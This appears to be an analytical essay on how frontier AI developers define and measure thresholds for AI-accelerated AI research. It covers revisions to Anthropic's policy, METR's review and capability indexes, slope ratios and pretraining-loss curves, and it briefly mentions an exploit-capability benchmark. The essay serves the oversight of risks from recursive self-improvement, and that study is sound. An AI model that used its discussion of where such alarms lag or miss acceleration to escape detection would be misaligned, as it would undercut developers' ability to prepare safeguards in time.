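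ExploitBench also offers a better way to measure headroom, because it gives credit for partial progress. It splits an attack into 16 steps, from triggering a crash to running the attacker's own code. Claude Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits and Claude Opus 4.8 produced two, so a count of complete attacks would have put both near zero. But Sonnet 5 averaged 4.2 of the 16 steps and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6. Opus 5 then averaged 10.1 steps, not quite double the Opus 4.8 average, while the number of complete exploits rose about fiftyfold.

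## Acceleration as a threshold in its own right

Most capability thresholds describe what a model could do for an attacker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for the pace of AI progress, because AI that speeds up AI research could lead models to reach all the other thresholds sooner.

Suppose a developer's models will reach a threshold for biological weapons after another fourfold increase in effective compute, and the safeguards will take six months to build. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the models reach the threshold in 7.6 months and the safeguards are ready. If the pace doubles, so that a ninefold increase takes only six months, the models reach it in 3.8 months and the safeguards are about two months late. The models would also reach the other thresholds early, so the developer would have several sets of safeguards to finish at once. AI might speed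 up the work on safeguards too, but some of it, such as rebuilding a data centre's security, probably can't go much faster.

Anthropic gives much the same reason in its policy: automating AI research could speed up progress until all the other threats it lists "develop very quickly". When the company first added a threshold for AI research, in October 2024, it also worried that advances could outpace its ability to evaluate them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds the danger of theft, since someone who stole such a model could use it to build more powerful ones.

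### The three definitions

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, the company can cross its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. Or it could see "dramatic acceleration", meaning a doubling of the pace of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

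The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets a Critical level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by causing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3. An equivalent step would have to take about four weeks.

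Google has separate Critical Capability Levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has substantially sped up progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
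| Speed-up | Double | Fivefold | "Substantially" faster |
| Baseline | The expected rate and the fastest extended rate, both without significant AI contributions | 2024 | Historical rates |
| Duration | None given | Several months | None given |
| Role of AI | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the improvement | Use of the model causes the speed-up |
| Can a forecast be enough? | Yes | No | No |

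Anthropic's threshold, a doubled pace of progress, is the lower of the two that have a number. If normal progress is ninefold a year, a doubled pace is 81-fold a year, and OpenAI's fivefold pace is 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI also has a lower level, called High, for a model that helps its researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. This level measures help to researchers, so it doesn't show how much faster AI is improving.

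Google's acceleration level describes something that has already happened, so by itself it gives no advance warning. Google's alert thresholds are supposed to provide that warning, but the company has not published a figure for the acceleration level's alert threshold. Google recommends weaker security for this level than for the automation level because it expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights of any one model less valuable to a thief.

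### Why double ninefold is 81-fold

In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings ninefold growth, from a threefold gain in compute multiplied by a threefold gain in algorithms. If the pace doubled, one year would bring two normal years' growth, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

Raising annual growth from ninefold to 18-fold increases the pace to only about 1.3 times normal, well short of double, because an 18-fold increase takes just under 16 months at the normal pace.

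Doubling the overall rate of progress also requires AI to more than double the speed of research. Automated research mainly improves algorithms, while training compute depends on money and the supply of chips. If compute still grows threefold a year, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3).

The company's own estimate of 35-fold annual growth between 2018 and 2024 gives a similar result. If compute kept growing at the same rate, doubling that pace would require software (algorithms and post-training) to improve almost 300-fold a year, about 2.7 times its earlier pace.

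Anthropic intends its doubling threshold to be crossed well before the outcome it fears most. In a passage from its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by Mowshowitz, the company describes automated research compounding until effective compute grows by a factor of between 10^3 and 10^10 in a year. It calls the threshold a "potential early warning" of this growth.

How early a doubling of the pace would give warning depends on the baseline. If normal growth is ninefold, the feared range starts at about three times the normal pace, so a doubling leaves some room. If normal growth is 35-fold, as Anthropic's own historical estimate suggests, doubling the pace gives 1,225-fold growth, which is just inside the range, so the warning would come at the point where the danger begins. Anthropic should say which baseline it has in mind.

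### The April revision

Anthropic has changed the definition twice in 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, bases its acceleration threshold on the rate of improvement in overall capabilities. It also makes replacing the company's research staff a separate way to cross the threshold. The new baseline is the rate of progress Anthropic would expect now if AI were not contributing significantly to research, replacing the earlier comparison with progress from 2018 to 2024.

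To find out what AI has contributed, it is better to compare Anthropic's rate of progress with the rate it would have without AI tools, since this allows for changes in staff, money and chips. But nobody can observe the rate without AI tools. Anthropic has to estimate it, and the estimate gets harder the longer its researchers have used those tools every day.

### The hard case behind the July revision

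A problem with the new baseline led to version 3.4. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed, perhaps because the easiest improvements had run out, and AI made up the difference. The overall pace would stay the same but be far faster than without AI. Anthropic decided that AI's contribution should not count as crossing the threshold if the overall pace was steady or falling.

The company's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each gain makes the next come faster. If AI's help keeps offsetting a slowdown from other causes, there could be a strong case that the pace will stay steady. It also admitted that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

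Anthropic therefore added a second baseline, so progress must now also be double the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI contributions. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models, so a single big jump can't set the threshold. Even so, using the fastest period sets a higher threshold than using the average. If growth averaged ninefold a year but ran at 15-fold during the fastest three generations (invented figures), the threshold would be 225-fold growth a year instead of 81-fold.

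The table applies the two comparisons to four invented cases. In each, the fastest past rate of growth in effective compute is ninefold a year.

| Case | Expected growth without AI help | Actual growth | Double the expected rate? | Double the fastest past rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace | 9x | 81x | Yes | Yes |
| New data centres double the pace | 81x | 81x | No | Yes |
| AI offsets a slowdown | 3x | 9x | Yes | No |
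| AI speeds up progress by half | 9x | 27x | No | No |

A slowdown offset by AI would have passed the comparison of rates under the April version, but under the July version, only the case in which AI doubles the pace passes.

After this comparison, it must also be plausible that automated research or engineering is a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In April it was enough that the trend "could" do so.

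### What a steady pace can rule out

In its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that if it measures no overall acceleration, it can be reasonably sure that AI is not causing any. On this view, measured acceleration would only call for more investigation.

The April argument holds only if the other causes of progress have not weakened, and a graph of capability can't show whether they have. If progress without AI would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, and AI brings it back to ninefold, the company measures no acceleration, even though AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been.

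A steady pace since July shows that Anthropic has not observed the doubling its definition requires. But the threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects, and a steady pace so far doesn't rule that out.

A hidden contribution could also become visible quickly. Suppose the slowdown in the example ends because a new data centre opens. If AI still doubles whatever pace the company would otherwise have, growth jumps from ninefold to 81-fold a year, without any improvement in AI's research ability. If AI instead adds a fixed threefold gain, growth rises to 27-fold, which is below the threshold. The first assumption seems more natural if AI makes every researcher faster, and the second if it does separate work. Either way, progress would speed up sharply, with no warning in the pace measured beforehand.

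Something like the hard case may already have happened. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the AI progress he was seeing with a company graph that implied no substantial acceleration from AI. He considered whether progress was getting harder in other ways, limiting its pace, but thought this was a stretch.

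A company could deal with much of this problem by reporting what goes into its research, such as spending on compute and staff, alongside the pace of progress. If capability rises steadily while this spending falls, something else is making up the difference, and AI is an obvious candidate. A large hidden contribution from AI is less likely if spending is also rising steadily, though research could still be getting harder.

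### Faster researchers and faster progress

AI can make researchers much more productive without speeding up progress by the same amount. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, and a company with twice as many ideas may not have the chips to test them. Anthropic also expects diminishing returns to research effort, so it thinks doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling its headcount or each employee's output.

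Doubling researchers' productivity could fall far short of doubling the pace of effective-compute growth. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research effort. Doubling everyone's productivity would then make algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast, or about 4.7-fold a year instead of threefold. With compute still growing threefold, effective compute would grow 14-fold a year, only about 20% faster than the normal pace. To reach 81-fold, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before, so researchers would have to become nine times as productive.

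The square root is a guess, and a different assumption would change these figures a lot. But the direction is clear, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 is consistent with it. According to Benzinga, by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production software, but the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

This is a good reason to keep productivity surveys and counts of AI-written code separate from measures of capability. The surveys and counts are still useful as early signs, because a company should normally see its researchers speed up before their work leads to better models.

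### A company's pace and a model's contribution

A company can also speed up for reasons unrelated to its models' research ability, such as hiring more people, buying more chips or building better tools. Anthropic uses the term "AI-attributable acceleration" for the part of a speed-up that comes from AI systems doing AI research. It wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI development speeds up further AI development, and an alarm based only on overall pace would also go off when the company opened a data centre.

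Claude Mythos Preview, for example, improved on its predecessors by more than expected from the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded in April that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The written standard for attribution is fairly low. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation was a substantial cause of a doubling, not prove it. Uncertainty should therefore count in favour of treating the threshold as crossed, and a company that wants to attribute a doubling to something else needs good evidence for the alternative.

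Anthropic's policy distinguishes automated research and engineering from "general productivity", but the boundary is blurred. A coding assistant makes an engineer more productive by automating part of the engineering, so the same speed-up could fit either description.

Knowing what caused an acceleration helps predict whether it will continue, but matters much less for scheduling safeguards. If new data centres double the pace of progress, a developer has half the usual time before its models reach a threshold. An alarm that ignores this kind of acceleration may correctly detect whether there is a feedback loop and still leave the developer too little time to prepare.

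### METR's objection

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The company argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that this was enough to consider the risk from automated research low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed that this was enough.

METR objects that AI could dramatically speed up progress before it fully automates research. Suppose AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the overall direction. Research would not be fully automated, but progress might still become enormously faster and bring the risks that Anthropic was worried about. The objection is especially strong because Anthropic's policy at the time already defined the threshold as a speed-up, so ruling out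 full automation did not show that the threshold was uncrossed.

METR also objected to the evidence that full automation was far away, which came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%, which covers both a negligible chance and a 49% one.

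Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly given that answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR recommended adding an answer option for chances below 1%, using more neutral wording and surveying a larger sample. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which would also help with the hard case.

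Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

Anthropic has addressed the possibility of acceleration without full automation, though not as a direct reply. METR had sent the company a draft list of disagreements on 25 March, and the system card for Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, a month before METR's review. In the card, Anthropic accepts that a model could dramatically speed up progress through fairly narrow abilities, but considers this unlikely by default. Many talented people and a great deal of compute already go into improving its models,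 so it expects that AI would need one of two things to double the pace:

- abilities broad enough to replace at least many senior researchers and engineers
- extreme specialised abilities in core areas of AI research, which the company expects its staff would readily notice.

Both organisations accept that dramatic acceleration could come before full automation, but they differ on how long before. METR's example might satisfy Anthropic's condition about broad abilities, since a model that carried out all the research would have taken over much of what senior engineers do. Anthropic's argument is weaker if running experiments is the main bottleneck, because removing that bottleneck could help a great deal even at a company that already has many talented people.

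The evidence from August fits METR's order of events but does not show how large the gap is. Anthropic's research had already sped up, while the best internal model in its Risk Report could not yet replace its staff. That model could diagnose 62.8% of the problems in CoBench, a set of difficult problems that the staff had already solved, and Mowshowitz reports that the company associates a score of 85% with the ability to replace them. But the speed-up was less than a doubling, and SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic judged in August that it had not yet met the threshold, though with less confidence than before.

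## Measuring acceleration with capability indexes

To show that the pace of AI progress has doubled, a company needs a measure that stays informative for years. Single tests rarely last that long, because models saturate most of them within months or a few years. Anthropic has tracked its pace with its capability index since April 2026. The index's slope increased that month, and the company attributed the increase to human research. By November, METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Other measures from the same year give mixed results.

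### Putting many tests on one scale

Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It uses the item response formula from the discussion of headroom, which predicts scores from a model's capability C, a test's difficulty D and the steepness *a*. To build an index, researchers run the formula backwards, because they have the scores and need the capabilities and difficulties:

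C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ a

Suppose three models have taken two tests, *a* is 1 for both, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0 (these figures are invented).

- Model X took only the easy test and scored 80%, which gives it a capability of 1.39.
- Model Y took both. Its 95% on the easy test gives it a capability of 2.94. It scored 40% on the hard test, so that test lies 0.41 above the model, at 3.35.
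- Model Z took only the hard test and scored 70%, which puts it 0.85 above that test, at 4.20.

X and Z have no test in common, but Y shares a test with each, so X and Z can be compared on the same scale. Z is 2.81 ahead of X, and the scale predicts that X would score about 12% on the hard test.

Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so a computer searches for the values that leave the smallest overall error. The Rosetta Stone paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models add few connections. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the paper set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale with larger numbers.

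The formula doesn't use dates or training compute, yet the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That makes the index a promising way to look for changes in the speed of progress.

The index is a single number, so it can't show that a model is good at some things and bad at others. Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The index also depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are divided. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice.

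The index is also least reliable near the top of a test. In the example above, a rise from 95% to 98% on the easy test would add 0.95 to a model's capability, while a rise from 50% to 53% would add only 0.12. A few badly written questions could therefore change a very capable model's score considerably.

### Breakpoints and slope ratios

To look for acceleration, researchers plot the scores of the best models against time and fit two straight lines, one before a breakpoint and one after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means capability is rising twice as fast.

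The Rosetta Stone paper used an automated search to place the breakpoint in April 2024, a few months before reasoning models arrived. The slope rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The paper treated the method as a prompt for further investigation, partly because it raised false alarms in 38% of simulations without acceleration.

The ratio depends heavily on where the later period begins. Suppose a company's best models have gained a point a month, reaching 112 in month 12, 115 in month 15 and 118 in month 18. In month 20 the company finishes a model that scores 126, instead of the 120 expected from the trend. The table shows the later slope measured from three starting points.

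| Later period starts | Rise to the new model | Points per month | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | 8 points in 2 months | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Month 15 | 11 points in 5 months | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Month 12 | 14 points in 8 months | 1.75 | 1.75 |

All three ratios describe the same result, a score six points above the old line. Nobody can tell from these scores whether the company has sped up or made a one-off gain, but later models would help settle it. Their scores should stay about six points above the old line if the gain was a one-off, and rise increasingly far above it if the company has sped up.

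### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method into its own index, the Anthropic ECI, and introduced it in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Data on most of the roughly 300 models came from Epoch AI's public dataset, but most of the benchmarks were Anthropic's own. Few models have been tested on both Anthropic's benchmarks and those in the public index, so the company warns against comparing scores between the two indexes.

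Anthropic based the trend on each model's best configuration and excluded any model that did not advance the company's own frontier. This left only a few data points, but Anthropic argued that the earlier trend had been steady enough for a real departure to stand out.

It then calculated the slope ratio with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The results ranged from 1.86, just short of a doubling, to 4.3, so the ratio alone could not show whether the pace had doubled.

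The company reran the analysis with groups of benchmarks and models removed. It also refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The company writes in one part of the card that the removal tests confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Both statements can be true if the trend kept bending upward, but by different amounts.

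The index was also least precise for Mythos Preview, which is the last point and so has the most influence on the later slope. If the new model's score in the invented example were uncertain by three points either way, the ratio for the shortest period could range from 2.5 to 5.5.

### Why Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic accepted that its progress had bent upwards but concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. It gave four reasons.

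Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews. It traced the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, and the people involved confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. The company admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research, although it showed more to outside reviewers. Interviews are a sensible way to explain a sudden jump, since one or two ideas may account for most of it, but they are worse at detecting many small contributions. If AI tools had let a team run more experiments, nobody would have named the tools as the source of an idea, even if they had helped the team reach it sooner.

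Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects past progress. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so even a bend caused by AI would not show that Mythos Preview itself had crossed the threshold. This objection is right when judging one model, but it matters much less to a company that wants to know whether its pace has doubled, because if earlier models had caused the bend, the company would have crossed the threshold sooner.

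The same delay makes the slope ratio a late alarm. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The model's effect on research could not appear in the index until Anthropic had trained later models with its help.

Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions. It found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company acknowledged a selection bias, because it had concentrated on positive claims. Such checks can lower the estimate of a reported contribution, but they miss any that nobody reported.

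These checks are good evidence that Mythos Preview had not made a breakthrough on its own. They are weaker evidence about acceleration, because a model that reliably carries out other people's ideas could speed up research a great deal if carrying them out is the slow part.

### From fourfold productivity to less than twofold progress

The remaining reason came with numbers. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be with no AI at all. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about fourfold. (A geometric mean suits multiples, so answers of twofold and eightfold average to fourfold.)

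Anthropic then estimated that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of less than two, after allowing for the chips that research also needs. It added that productivity would have to rise by roughly another factor of ten for the pace of progress to double in this way.

The company did not publish the relationship it assumed between productivity and progress, but its two statements allow a rough reconstruction. This reconstruction assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to a fixed power of productivity. If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, the exponent is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. The table shows how much this result depends on the exponent.

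| Exponent | Speed-up from fourfold productivity | Productivity gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3× | 40× |
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 4× |

If the exponent were 0.5, the staff's answers would imply that Mythos Preview had already doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on an exponent that outsiders can't inspect.

The fourfold figure may be too high for this purpose. People find it hard to judge their own productivity, a problem METR had raised about the staff survey in Anthropic's February report. The figure is also relative to work without any AI, while the earlier trend in the index already included some help from older models. If those models had doubled productivity, Mythos Preview would have added only another doubling.

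Later evidence makes a very low exponent harder to defend. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns in its November assessment of Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. This counts against the idea that a chip shortage had already offset most of the benefit, though it doesn't establish an exponent of 0.5.

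### Readings from April to August

The first follow-up measurement suggested a one-off gain. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that the model was 1.0 point above a trend of 13.6 points a year, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. At that rate, Opus 4.7 was about four weeks ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months.

This was a weak test, however, because Mythos models are larger than Opus models. Mythos Preview may have been so far ahead partly because of its size, and a smaller model released later could fall near the old line whether or not research had sped up. Comparing models of the same family would be better, but that means waiting longer for each reading.

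The summer's results, by contrast, fit a faster underlying pace of progress. Opus 5 matched the larger Mythos 5 on the index in July, about a month after Mythos 5 appeared. But the 95% interval on Opus 5's score was more than nine points wide, or about eight months of progress at the old rate, so this one comparison is weak evidence.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of its Risk Report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

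Outsiders who followed only public models missed little of the acceleration, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of posts that includes redrawn versions of METR's chart. The August report also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2. That model and an early version of another internal model, Model 3, were only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, that is a lead of three weeks.

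The gap was larger by the autumn. Model 4, which Anthropic finished in September or October, scored 178.6, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's assessment. Opus 5.5 scored 174.5 and Mythos 5.1 172.5. Model 4's lead of 4.1 points over Opus 5.5 equals about seven weeks of progress.

Scores from different documents may not be comparable. Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 161.3 in July, and METR's assessment put Mythos 5.1 at 172.5. The difference implies a rise of 11 points in about three months, or 45 a year, well above even the faster trend. Anthropic probably refitted the index or added benchmarks in between, which can move every model's score.

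### METR's estimate of a doubling

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks before publishing its assessment on 5 November. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that, by METR's main measurement, Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before that.

Most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They also thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, although METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. The estimate covers well-specified tasks. Benchmarks consist of such tasks, so the index can't show whether models are improving as quickly at vague or open-ended work.

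A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply to a measurement like this. The recent rate of 29 points a year and METR's ratio of 1.9 imply an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. If the baseline is the 13.6 points a year from the Opus 4.7 card, the ratio is 2.1. The two baselines come from different fits and the difference between them is much smaller than METR's range, but switching from the first to the second moves the company from below the threshold to above it.

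The day after METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in its stock-market filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, mainly because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to judge the cause largely from the shape of the curve. At least two other explanations fit that shape reasonably well.

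### Two other explanations for Anthropic's curve

Reinforcement learning is one possible explanation for the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the AI commentator nostalgebraist noted that the public index had already sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models and did not appear in Anthropic's. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, and Anthropic did so later.

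This explanation avoids the oddity of giving two very similar accelerations completely different causes. Nobody attributed the 2024 acceleration to AI coding agents, because agents were not good enough at the time. The explanation also accounts for why the industry's frontier has not sped up twice and reached four times its original pace.

But the two causes could overlap. Anthropic may have got more out of reinforcement learning in late 2025 because AI agents were helping to build the training tasks and run the experiments. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training, its index should keep rising at the new rate, whereas if AI is speeding up research and each generation helps more than the last, the index should start rising even faster.

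The other explanation is that Mythos Preview's size caused a one-off jump. METR had rejected a jump with no change in speed, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the chart quite well. In that case, Anthropic would still have accelerated substantially, but by less than a doubling.

### A sharper bend in pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI released a different kind of record, the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Progress in prediction should therefore help to explain progress in everything else.

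OpenAI reported the loss as log-perplexity, for which lower values are better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. Its log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a two-piece line to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's 13 published models. The company had measured them all on the same unseen data from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

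Under an ordinary scaling law, the loss should fall more and more slowly, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. On the invented curve used earlier to explain effective compute, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.10 and the next by 0.08. A sevenfold acceleration therefore requires much faster growth in compute, much better methods, or both.

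OpenAI's recent history may provide a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated and then used its spare compute for larger runs. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the default explanation.

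The published losses are consistent with a stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. This long flat stretch makes the later slope look steeper. If the record starts in late 2022, the two slopes imply a total fall of about 0.19 over four years, an average of 0.047 a year. The pace since February is about 3.3 times that average, which is still fast but less than half the headline ratio.

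A catch-up should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements. There is no sign of this so far, since the fall continues with the company's next internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit. A few more models should show whether the rate holds.

The bend in the curve may be partly due to how it was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the fragments a model predicts. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer produces longer fragments, which are harder to predict one at a time, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the later models look worse than they should. That would have flattened the early part of the curve and exaggerated the bend. OpenAI also acknowledges its sample of unseen data is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz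 doubts this but thinks it is possible.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task.

The Rosetta Stone team found that time horizons and index scores agree closely. A linear rise of 0.55 units a year on their index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, which increase 7.6-fold a year, or double about every four months.

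Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a model's time horizon goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight, at equal intervals. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours gained but steady if measured in doublings. Developers need to choose a measure before they set an alarm, because afterwards they could pick whichever gives the more convenient answer.

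In 2024 the doubling time of METR's horizons appeared to shorten from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold acceleration. This is close to the Rosetta Stone result for the same year, but the two measures share some weaknesses because both depend on well-defined tasks with easily checked answers.

### Why the gauges disagree

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. The table lists this alongside the other readings.

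| Gauge | Whose models | Breakpoint | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The industry's best | April 2024 | 1.95× |
| METR's time horizons | The industry's best | 2024 | 1.75× |
| Anthropic's index, April 2026 | Anthropic's best | Three tried | 1.86–4.3× |
| Anthropic's index, assessed by METR | Anthropic's best | October 2025 | 1.9× |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | Google's | None reported | Steady |
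| OpenAI's pretraining loss | OpenAI's | February 2026 | 7.1× |

Some of the differences come from measuring different companies. The steady trend in Google's index is compatible with the bend in Anthropic's, but it is some evidence against the view that AI assistance is speeding up research everywhere, since Google's researchers also use AI heavily. They may benefit less from it, or Google's progress may depend more on compute.

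An industry-wide measure can also accelerate when no individual company does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Total growth rose because Anthropic's share of revenue had increased. Similarly, an index of the industry's best models can accelerate when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

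The public index is also too coarse to detect small changes quickly. On Epoch AI's scale, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3 and the December 2024 Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 135.2. The intervals around these scores are about 9 and 13 points wide, so the order of the two models is uncertain.

The choice of tasks can also affect whether an index shows acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may explain why progress on this index stayed steady. An index made mostly of tasks that developers train for could exaggerate how much progress in general ability has sped up.

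A more basic reason that pretraining loss and capability indexes disagree is that they measure different stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, makes the same distinction. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but it doesn't reflect anything the model learns later.

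A developer that watched only loss between 2023 and 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI had almost stopped making progress, even though its finished models were improving quickly. In 2026, loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's index, the MCI, showed a matching break in its trend.

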